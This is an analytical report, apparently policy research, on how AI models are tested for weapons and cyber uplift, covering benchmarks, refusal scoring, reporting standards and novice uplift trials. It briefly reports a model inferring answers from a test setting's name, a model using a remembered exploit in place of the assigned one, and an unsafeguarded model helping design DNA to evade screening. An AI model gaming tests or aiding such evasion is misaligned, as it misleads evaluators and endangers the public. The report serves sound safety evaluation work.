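The 96% figure measures a safeguard and does not measure Claude's nuclear knowledge. The classifier would label the 300 prompts the same way whether the model behind it knew nothing about nuclear weapons or a great deal. *BioTIER* (2026), a biological benchmark, also tests a safeguard by measuring whether models withhold certain topics when users ask about them directly. A very capable model can do well on such a test by refusing reliably.

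Officials could in principle use the NNSA's method to test capabilities by grading answers instead of labelling conversations. But that would be harder to do openly, since a verdict on a weapons design might itself be Restricted Data.

### Reporting what can't be published

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. They drew it up with advice from 23 experts in government, industry and elsewhere. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, and a company's report earns one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion.

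| Group | Some of what the report should include |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The actor and type of misuse, the scores that would indicate or rule out a dangerous capability, and a sample question |
| Test construction | The number and type of questions, and how the grading worked |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards in force and the methods used to draw out its best performance |
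| Model performance | Average or best scores, the uncertainty and the number of runs |
| Baselines | Who the human participants were and how they did, or why there were none |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, any notable disagreements and the time allowed for review before release |

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the rule about scores with an invented test of laboratory troubleshooting. Before running it, the evaluator declares that a score below 60%, the level of novices with science degrees, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert ability. A score of 60% or more would be only weak evidence of that ability and would lead to further testing. This use of an easy proxy is sensible because a model that fails a multiple-choice test is unlikely to do better in a real laboratory, but only if the questions cover the right techniques and the elicitation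 was thorough.

The standard lets companies black out the hazardous parts of a sample question as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. In the standard's example, McCaslin and colleagues hide the pathogen, the genes and the steps, but show what the question asks for and how hard it is compared with the rest of the test. A company can withhold other sensitive details and still get full credit if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes a statement from that body.

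STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, so a company could earn full marks for a clear account of a poor test. McCaslin and colleagues warn readers not to use STREAM directly to decide whether a model is safe.

US officials have published less specific expectations. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes a chemical and biological team that creates benchmarks, tests models that predict and design molecules, and studies what the results mean for national security. The team also works with government and industry experts to improve the methods. But the page sets no rules for other evaluators. The International Network's guide deliberately leaves out how to build new tests and interpret results, which are the hardest parts of a weapons evaluation.

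A statement from an independent body is the closest thing in STREAM to the cleared panel that examined Skipjack, and readers again have to trust that the reviewers saw everything relevant. A reviewer who confirms only that they received the missing details vouches for much less than one who confirms that the details support the company's conclusion.

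## What have unclassified tests of AI models shown?

Leading AI models now outscore most specialists on written questions about virology experiments and can carry out long attacks on simulated computer networks. Public tests have shown much less about chemical weapons, and the main public scores on nuclear weapons are well over a year old. Most of the evidence comes from system cards, the reports AI companies publish with new models. Government testers have also published some results, mostly about hacking.

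### Nuclear weapons

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rated the model's danger in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has no nuclear rating. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has the same three areas.

OpenAI used to test its models' nuclear knowledge. It gave o1, released in December 2024, two sets of multiple-choice questions. One had 222 questions on nuclear engineering, mainly on topics relevant to stopping the spread of weapons. OpenAI reported that o1 beat its older model GPT-4o "by 20%", which could mean 20 percentage points or a fifth more correct answers. The other set had 87 questions requiring expert or tacit knowledge, on subjects such as sabotage and the theft of radioactive material. It averaged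 fewer than ten questions per subject, too few to show where the model was strong.

Nine experts also held 42 conversations with a version of o1 that OpenAI hadn't trained to refuse dangerous requests. The final ratings were Low risk for 32 conversations and Medium for 10, on a scale that continues to High and Critical. Four conversations were first rated High, but OpenAI sent those to other experts, who lowered all four ratings. OpenAI doesn't describe a second review of conversations first rated Low or Medium, so the process it describes could only have corrected ratings that were too high.

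OpenAI acknowledged that its main weakness was having used no classified information or Restricted Data, which "limits our ability to assess certain steps in the weapons development process". It said a comprehensive evaluation would need the Department of Energy. It still concluded, from the unclassified information it had, that the released o1 couldn't meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear weapon. That conclusion partly reflects a safeguard, because the released model refused every prompt that had led to a Medium or High rating. The experts included people with government experience, but any who knew Restricted Data weren't free to tell a company which of the model's answers were right.

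OpenAI reused the question sets for its next few models. In April 2025, it revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines which dangers it measures, and moved nuclear and radiological risk from the tracked categories to a list of research topics. The revised framework called for consulting the US government about safeguards in this area because classified information is difficult to handle. Nuclear results therefore probably disappeared because OpenAI couldn't do the test properly, not because a test had shown the risk to be small.

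Anthropic also changed how it covers these risks. Its card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a heading for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, has a section on chemical and biological risks but none on nuclear risks. Readers lost less information than this suggests, because Anthropic had already explained in its 2025 cards that it ran no nuclear evaluations of its own, relied on the NNSA, and didn't publish the NNSA's results.

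Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* (November 2025) and the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* still include nuclear risk, but they group it with chemical, biological and radiological misuse in one domain. A single verdict on all four could rest almost entirely on biology tests.

### Virology questions and expert scores

The best-known biological test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the non-profit SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety and published in April 2025. It has 322 questions about problems in virology experiments, some with images. Each question offers four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Guessing rarely works, because a question with four statements has 15 possible selections and one with ten has 1,023.

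SecureBio recruited 36 virologists to answer questions in their own specialities, with internet access. They averaged 22.1%. The best model in the original paper, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8%. In September 2026, Anthropic reported 58% for Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI reported 56% for GPT-6 Astra.

The all-or-nothing marking accounts for much of the experts' low score. If every question had six statements and a virologist judged each one correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others, the virologist would get only about 22% of whole questions right (0.78⁶). On the same assumptions, a model that scores 56% judges about 91% of statements correctly. The models are still clearly ahead, but comparing 78% with 91% gives a better idea of the gap between an expert's advice and a model's than comparing 22% with 56%.

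Scores on the VCT have nearly stopped rising. Anthropic's last three large models scored 55%, 59% and 58%, and each score has a margin of error of about five percentage points because the test has 322 questions. When Anthropic updated the software that runs the test, Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, reversing their order. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a similar pattern for OpenAI's November model, with mixed changes across biology benchmarks and no distinct jump in ability.

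Scores on the UK AI Security Institute's private question sets showed the same early rise. The institute reported in its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that models had caught up with its PhD-level experts on open-ended biology and chemistry questions in 2024 and had since beaten them by up to 60%. The best models were up to 90% better than the experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

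### What counts as an answer

GPT-6 Astra has at least three VCT scores, all from within a few weeks of its release, because testers disagree about what to do with refusals. OpenAI's plain score is 55.78%. If it counts every refusal as a correct answer, which gives a deliberately pessimistic upper bound, the score is 63.11%. SecureBio leaves refused questions out altogether and got 57.8% on a pre-release version. In symbols, if *c* is the share of questions answered correctly and *r* the share refused:

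**Plain score = c; upper bound = c + r; score on answered questions = c / (1 − r)**

How refusals are counted hardly matters on the VCT, where every version of the score is far above the experts', but it determines whether Astra reaches the threshold for concern on another OpenAI test. That test has 60 multiple-choice questions, written with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting at every stage of making a biological weapon. OpenAI's threshold is 80%, the score from taking the experts' most common answer to each question. Astra got 38 questions right (63.33%), refused 16 and got 6 wrong, so counting refusals as correct raises its score to 90%. It would have reached the threshold by getting 10 of the 16 refused questions right, which seems likely given how well it did on the rest.

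Refusal rates can also change between versions of one model. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with the outer layer of safeguards turned off, rarely refused to help design DNA that would evade suppliers' screening. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every time. A tester who compared the two versions' scores without accounting for refusals might have concluded that the second was less capable.

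Readers need such details to compare two companies' scores. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin helped write. They found gaps in all three, with the sample questions and the account of elicitation among the weaker parts.

### Saturated tests

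A test is saturated when it can no longer separate one strong model from another. OpenAI thinks this may have happened to the Gryphon questions and may be happening to TroubleshootingBench, a set of 156 questions about mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures, and is considering retiring both. Astra scored only 48% on TroubleshootingBench (63% with refusals counted as correct), but a test can stop being useful while scores are still well below 100% if the remaining questions are ambiguous or have doubtful answer keys.

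The VCT has lost most of its value as a warning because every leading model now scores above the expert baseline, though models still don't answer everything correctly. A low score was always the test's most useful result, and leading developers' models can no longer get one. The test can still help with evaluating small models, or with checking whether a developer has managed to remove dangerous knowledge.

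Astra fell short on only one of the four tests that OpenAI uses to judge help for beginners. That test, ProtocolQA Open-Ended, has 108 questions about errors in published laboratory procedures. Astra scored 41%, or 45% with refusals counted as correct, against a threshold of 54% taken from 19 scientists with PhDs. This result is odd because the model beat specialists on obscure virology problems but did worse than good scientists on common procedures. Perhaps short written answers expose gaps that lists of statements hide. OpenAI still treated the model as High risk as a precaution.

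AI companies now routinely treat their best models as dangerous as a precaution. OpenAI first did so in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, when it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic had added protections to Claude Opus 4 two months earlier on similar grounds. Once a company assumes that all its best models are this dangerous, another high score doesn't change how it treats them.

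### Harder biology tests

Developers have responded by testing for a higher level of danger, at which a model could help experts create a new kind of weapon. Anthropic sets this threshold at a model that could replace one of the few world-leading specialists such a project would need. It judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 could not. Expert testers found that the model produced few original ideas and made errors that only a knowledgeable user would catch. The biologists gave it a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time and 4 means it is comparable to a world-leading expert.

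OpenAI now relies mainly on asking models to predict the results of unpublished experiments, which they can't have memorized. In one test, the model receives laboratory measurements for about half of 411 small changes to a human protein and has to predict the effects of the rest. Astra scored 0.40 (1 is perfect), below OpenAI's threshold of 0.60, and it also fell below the thresholds on the other three tests of this kind. But OpenAI says that most of these thresholds are hard to set. It based them on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, so how reassuring a score below them is depends on how well those people estimated where danger begins.

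Two older tests that OpenAI is retiring show how a hard benchmark can go wrong. In one, the model had to identify which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. Testers didn't tell it that exactly one would, but some versions of the model inferred this from "single_true" in the name of a software setting. In the other, a second AI model scored the answers, so the tested model might have scored higher only by imitating the scorer's mistakes more closely.

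The newest tests are smaller and more exploratory. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) describes Bio-Probe, which tests whether a model can predict if an experiment will support a hypothesis. It uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Using unpublished results is a sensible way to avoid contamination, but the sample is tiny.

Anthropic also plans to drop a SecureBio test in which models design DNA fragments to get past suppliers' screening. Mythos 5.1 met all five of the test's criteria for only one of ten viruses, but Anthropic doubts the grading because the automatic grader may reject designs that would work and pass some that wouldn't.

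### Chemical weapons

Chemical weapons have received far less attention. OpenAI rates biological and chemical danger together and uses its biology tests as the indicator for both, reasoning that a biological attack could be worse. Anthropic's automated tests in this category are also all biological. Its chemistry evidence for Mythos 5.1 came from three experts. Two thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0, meaning it was no more useful than a textbook or a simple web search.

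Biological weapons could do more harm than chemical ones, which is a good reason to test biology first. But virology scores may not predict how much a model would help with chemistry, which needs different materials and skills. Aum Shinrikyo killed people with sarin and failed with anthrax, so a chemical attack may be more likely than a biological one.

### Government reports on Chinese models

CAISI's main published reports on recent Chinese models measure capability for only one of the risks named in its mandate, hacking. All of the models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

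In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the scores with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams:

**P(model solves task) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))**

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty, and the computer finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. CAISI then converts ability to a points scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260. The 460-point difference means about 14 times the odds, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek solves half the time.

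CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the leading American models. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the gap was about two months. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and included some private ones, which makes its estimate more credible. But its benchmarks barely test weapons knowledge. They cover biology and chemistry only in general science exams, and a model that is average overall could still be unusually good at one dangerous subject.

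CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, finished in July 2026, included a biology section. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. CAISI asked it sensitive biology questions, and it answered more of them, in more detail, than American models did. The test "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy", so a long, confident wrong answer could count against the model as much as a correct one.

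For an open-weight model, whether it refuses matters less than whether its answers are right, because, as CAISI points out, anyone who downloads the model can remove its refusals. CAISI published nothing on whether the answers were right, and no test of chemical or nuclear weapons knowledge. It may well have run such tests, since it has a team that builds chemical and biological benchmarks. Would-be attackers could use an official score to choose which free model to download, which is reasonable grounds for keeping it private.

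*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American report on Moonshot AI's model, covers only hacking. It appeared on 23 July, a few days before the company planned to release the weights. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and measures how far it gets towards taking over the program. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never gained full control, while the best American models did so on about 20 of the flaws.

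In the other test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if somebody gave it a way in. They also pointed out that the simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built route to the end.

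These cyber results come closer to measuring the real task than any of the biology results, because ExploitBench uses real flaws and its grader checks whether the attack works. But such tests quickly become outdated. In CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2, the best model scored 57% on ExploitBench. In September OpenAI reported 100% for GPT-6 Astra, though with more generous scoring that combined the best of five attempts.

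OpenAI suspects that Astra's memory of published flaws inflated that result. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead took control using a different published flaw it remembered. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

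The table summarizes these results. Where there are two OpenAI scores, the second counts refusals as correct.

| Domain | Test | Human baseline | Result | Limit stated by the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 222 multiple-choice questions | None given | o1 beat GPT-4o "by 20%" (December 2024) | OpenAI: no classified information or Restricted Data, so it couldn't assess some steps |
| Nuclear | 42 expert conversations | None given | o1: 32 Low, 10 Medium (December 2024) | OpenAI: the same |
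| Biological | Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1%, average of 36 virologists | Mythos 5.1: 58%; GPT-6 Astra: 56% or 63% | OpenAI: scores are a lower bound on what a model could do |
| Biological | Gryphon tacit knowledge questions | 80%, most common expert answers | GPT-6 Astra: 63% or 90% | OpenAI: many refusals, and possibly saturated |
| Biological | DNA screening evasion | None given | Mythos 5.1: all criteria met for 1 of 10 viruses | Anthropic: a passing design might not work |
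| Biological | CAISI's sensitive questions | None given | GLM-5.2 answered more than US models | CAISI: measures compliance and detail, not accuracy |
| Chemical | Anthropic's expert ratings | Scale from textbook (0) to world-leading expert (4) | Mythos 5.1: two experts comparable to a specialist, one 0 | Anthropic: hard to say with full confidence whether the model passes the lower threshold |
| Cyber | ExploitBench | None given | GPT-6 Astra: 100%; Kimi K3: 32% | OpenAI: exposure to old flaws may have inflated its score |
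| Cyber | Simulated company network | About 20 hours for an expert | Kimi K3: step 17 of 32; best US models: 28.5 | UK AISI and CAISI: no defenders, and a deliberate route in |

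## What have trials with people shown about uplift?

In mid-2025, AI models greatly improved novices' answers to biology questions on a computer but made no clear difference to how many novices could finish related work in a laboratory. These results come from uplift trials, which compare people who have a model with people who don't. A trial comes closer to measuring uplift than a benchmark does because it tests people using the model. But trials are slow and need many participants, and the largest ones tested models that developers have since replaced.

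### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the actor in their threat model, usually novices, and assign them at random to two groups. The control group can use the internet, and the treatment group can also use the AI model. With enough people, random assignment evens out differences in talent and experience, so a large gap in the results is probably due to the AI model.

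Researchers should say publicly before the trial what will count as success. Otherwise they could look through a dozen outcomes afterwards and report the one with the most striking result. Participants always know whether they have a model, but the people who judge their work can be kept from knowing.

If *p₁* is the share of the treatment group that succeeds and *p₀* is the share of the control group, there are three common ways to compare them:

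**Difference = p₁ − p₀; risk ratio = p₁ / p₀; odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]**

Uplift is the difference in success rates, but ratios tend to sound more dramatic. If success rises from 5% to 17%, the difference is 12 percentage points, the risk ratio is 3.4 and the odds ratio is 3.9. Readers often mistake an odds ratio for a risk ratio, which exaggerates the effect.

With *n₁* and *n₀* people in the two groups, the usual 95% margin of error for the difference is:

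**Margin ≈ 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀)**

For 75 people in each group and success rates near 50%, that comes to 16 percentage points, so a trial of that size could easily miss an uplift of ten points. Researchers also report a P value, the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the model made no difference. By convention, they call a result statistically significant if P is below 0.05.

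A benchmark gives the model a clear question written by an expert, but a novice has to work out what to ask, notice when the answer is wrong, and carry out the advice. A trial captures failures at all of these steps and, unlike most benchmarks, also measures how well people do without the model.

### The planning trials of 2024 and 2025

In the early trials, people only wrote plans. In January 2024 Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of RAND reported on 12 small teams that had spent up to seven weeks planning a hypothetical biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two unnamed language models. Experts scored the plans and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. With so few teams, the study could have detected only a very large effect, so it was weak evidence that the models of 2023 were harmless.

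The same month, OpenAI published a trial with 100 people, half of them biologists with PhDs and half students. Some had only the internet, and the rest also had GPT-4. They answered questions about each stage of creating a biological threat, and graders scored their accuracy out of 10. Experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, and each comparison had only about 25 people per group.

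Anthropic reported a much larger effect in May 2025. It gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those with a version of Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to add protections to the model.

That ratio is much less certain than it looks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, criticize earlier uplift studies for having as few as 8 to 10 participants. Anthropic gave both averages a margin of 13 points, and if the control group's true average was 38%, the ratio falls to about 1.7. Even with a good written plan, somebody still has to carry it out.

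### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Earlier laboratory trials had ten or fewer participants or were short. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a far larger trial, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for the research organization Active Site. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus.

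Participants got a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and a list of objectives, but no instructions. They had to pick their materials from an inventory that also included irrelevant items. The control group could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but not post questions. The treatment group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use language models before being randomly assigned to a group.

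The main measure of success, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was finishing three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA and producing the virus. They lowered the pass mark for the virus task after the trial ended, but they didn't yet know who had been in which group, so they couldn't have done it to favour one side.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models | Risk ratio | Uncertainty |
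|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

The models' best result was in cell culture, where the treatment group also succeeded about six days earlier. The significant P value applies only to people who attended at least 35 sessions. Excluding the others weakens the protection of random assignment, because having a model may affect who gives up. Hong and colleagues also added the analysis in the last row after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they registered.

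People with AI models did tend to get further. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the treatment group was ahead at 21 of them. This count can make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the steps aren't independent. Anyone who reaches the sixth step of a task has also passed the first five, so a small early lead can reappear at later steps. Using a statistical model that allows for this better than a simple count, they estimated the probability that the AI models helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

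The models probably helped a little, but participants were underwhelmed. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. The treatment group thought less of the models in the eighth week than in the second, while the control group grew more convinced that a model would have helped.

### How large an effect could the trial have missed?

The tasks were much harder than Hong and colleagues had expected. They had assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the treatment group would finish the core tasks. A panel of experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted 12% and 27%. Only nine of the 153 participants finished, so the trial could detect only a very large effect.

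In the control group, five people finished and 71 didn't, a success rate of 6.6% and odds of about 0.07. If the models had doubled those odds, the treatment group's success rate would have been about 12.3%, a worrying rise. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size. If the models had tripled the odds, raising success to about 17%, the trial would still have missed the effect about one time in four.

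A trial would need roughly 400 people in each group, more than five times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The finding of no significant difference therefore rules out an effect so large that half the novices with models finish, but it doesn't rule out a doubling.

### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

A second look at the records weakens the common view that this result points to tacit knowledge as the real barrier. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, examined the treatment group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection, a problem that a model could in principle solve on a screen.

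The original analysis counted 56 people who requested the right pieces, only 12 of whom completed the task. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues counted only 33 who used the right pieces in their last attempt, and only 29 of those also used a suitable method. So of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a flawed plan and 17 had a workable plan but failed in the lab. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 41% succeeded.

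If all 60 people who requested materials had had a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who plan well may also be better at the hands-on work. But the models in the trial often gave wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The trial is therefore much better evidence about mid-2025 models than about what a novice could do with a model today.

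### Novices at computers

Zhang and colleagues tested much the same generation of models on computer-based biology and found a large effect. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, did longer design and coding tasks, and most did only one. The models included OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

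Overall, novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high.

Novices scored 5.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI models, while expert virologists averaged about 22%. People with no training can therefore get expert-level answers to some hard questions by asking a model. The scores don't make the novices better virologists, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and Zhang and colleagues gave the novices ample time.

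On most of the tests, the best model did better alone than novices did with its help. In one molecular biology test, models alone scored 49%, while novices using models scored 25%. The novices sometimes ignored a correct answer or talked themselves out of it. A benchmark score would have overstated what these novices could do, even on a task that only required choosing an answer.

The one exception to the overall pattern was a long virology design task, on which novices scored 53% with models and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the scientific paper that explained the method, and they suspect that this removed most of the models' advantage. If so, much of the uplift on other tasks came from finding the right information, and an actor who already has it would gain less.

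The written results depend on ten people, so one or two unusually good or bad users could have shifted them noticeably. Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. Some may have asked questions that the safeguards weren't designed to stop.

Even so, novices using similar models did more than three times as well on questions but perhaps only 1.4 times as well on a typical task in the laboratory trial. The most likely explanation is that a novice can copy down a correct answer without understanding it, but has to understand at least some of it to use it in the laboratory.

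### Problems that trials share

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift trials and identified nine recurring problems. The problem most specific to AI is that the model, which is the treatment being tested, may change during the trial. One interviewee described a model that began refusing more requests partway through a trial, after an update that the researchers couldn't reverse.

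Hong and colleagues let participants use new models as they came out, including GPT-5 in the trial's last weeks. This is realistic, because an attacker would upgrade too, but it means the result can't be attributed to any one model.

Control groups may also use AI, either by cheating or because search engines now include it. If everyone in the treatment group uses the model and a share *c* of the control group secretly does so too, with the same benefit, then:

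**Measured uplift = true uplift × (1 − c)**

A trial will underestimate uplift if people in the control group secretly use a model that helps them. Suppose people succeed 10% of the time without a model and 30% with one. If a quarter of the control group uses the model anyway, that group's success rate rises to 15%, and the measured uplift falls from 20 points to 15. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the laptops and the network, but four of their 76 control participants still admitted to occasionally using AI for help with the study. Leaving those four out didn't change the conclusions. Some of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggest an "amnesty" after a trial, in which participants can confess without losing their pay.

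A control group with no AI is also becoming unrealistic as AI tools spread into everyday work, and it can't isolate what one new release adds.

Participants' skill with models also complicates the results, because it varies and is improving. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the treatment group never uploaded an image to a model. More skilled users might have gained more, although Hong and colleagues found no sign that participants who used models more did better at cell culture.

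Some of this evidence also stays private. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 trials with their interviewees, and the researchers didn't expect to publish three of them, for commercial or security reasons. If companies and governments tend to withhold the most alarming results, the published record will make models look safer than they are.

Researchers have begun to propose common standards. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) borrows four questions from older experimental sciences: whether the statistics support the conclusion, whether the model caused the difference, whether the trial measured what it was meant to measure, and whether the result applies to other people and places. It adds a fifth principle, that others should be able to inspect and repeat the work. Paskov and colleagues leave the statistical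 question out of their scheme because their interviewees hardly raised it, although the laboratory trial's biggest weakness was statistical.

Official American guidance is still unfinished. The draft on uplift from NIST, numbered SP 2400-801, is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

Trials would be slow even with a perfect method. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models and helped run the laboratory trial, puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million and says it took four people more than a year. Four new leading models came out during the trial. METR suggests running large trials about twice a year to check whether the faster benchmarks still predict anything useful. It points out that this works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, so it wouldn't help with a model whose weights anybody can download.

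### From students to terrorists and states

Researchers can't recruit terrorists for a trial, so they have to draw conclusions from students doing harmless work. There is a reasonable case for this, because careless handling kills cells whatever the experimenter intends, and the basic techniques are the same for harmless and dangerous viruses. Hong and colleagues also made the work easier in some ways by giving students a working laboratory, simplifying some tasks and not asking them to join the tasks into one continuous project. A group working in secret would have to buy equipment without attracting attention and set everything up alone. If few students could finish even under good conditions, most lone beginners with the same models would probably have failed too.

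But more than half of each group learned to culture cells, which many people had expected to be difficult without a teacher. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. If this is right, completing the whole sequence was too demanding a measure of danger, and the modest gain in cell culture matters more than the lack of one in the main result.

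Attackers also differ from students in ways that an average conceals. The students had 156 hours, and a determined group could take years. It could choose its most talented members, and it needs only one of them to succeed. Suppose ten people work separately, each with the control group's 6.6% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

**1 − (1 − 0.066)¹⁰ ≈ 49%**

If a model doubles each person's odds, the figure rises to about 73%. An uplift of six percentage points for one person becomes 24 points for the group. This calculation is oversimplified, because real group members would share mistakes as well as successes, but a small individual effect can matter more when many people try.

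A group with trained scientists, such as Aum Shinrikyo, resembles the students even less. Its members might gain less from a model because they already know more, or gain more because they can ask better questions and recognize bad advice. OpenAI's 2024 trial is weak evidence that they would gain more, since the experts' gain was larger than the students', but neither gain was statistically significant.

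Even a large effect in the laboratory wouldn't raise the danger by the same factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. The doubling is a collective guess, but it is sensible to expect the risk to rise less than the uplift, because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and luck.

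These trials are almost no guide to how much a model would help a state programme. A government can hire specialists and keep trying for a decade, so its chance of eventual success may already be high. A model might instead save it time or money, or let it work with fewer people and so keep the programme secret more easily. A trial that counts how many novices finish within eight weeks doesn't measure these benefits.

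Trials with experts could measure some of it, and METR wants researchers to start developing them now. It expects them to be much harder, because expert teams are difficult to recruit, success in original research is difficult to define, and the work needs closer supervision. The trials so far also concern biology, and choosing a harmless stand-in for the hardest part of nuclear weapons design could itself reveal a secret.

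## What follows when a model fails or passes an unclassified evaluation?

A model passes an unclassified evaluation by showing the ability that worries the testers, so passing is the bad result. If a model fails the right test, it probably can't help a beginner much with a weapon, but it might still help a government a great deal. A pass proves less than a failure, because it removes a reason to think the model is safe but usually doesn't show that the model gives anyone uplift.

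Evaluators draw conclusions about weapons from test results in three main ways. In the bottleneck argument, they rule out uplift because the model failed. In the precautionary argument, they use a pass to justify protections. In the correlation argument, they use a model's score on an unclassified test to predict how it would do on classified material.

### The bottleneck argument

The bottleneck argument has four premises:

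1. The actor has to complete a certain stage, whatever route they take to the weapon.
2. The actor almost never completes that stage without the model.
3. Evaluators can test that stage, or a good proxy for it, with unclassified material.
4. The model gives the actor no real help with it.

If all four are true, the model can't raise the actor's chance of building the weapon by much, however good it is at the other stages. Evaluators therefore don't need to know what happens in the secret stages.

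Take an invented weapon with two stages, one open and one secret. The actor has to complete both, and success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the other. Tests show that the model is no help with the open stage, but nobody knows how much it helps with the secret one. Let *o* be the actor's chance at the open stage, *s* the chance at the secret stage without the model, and *s′* the chance at the secret stage with it:

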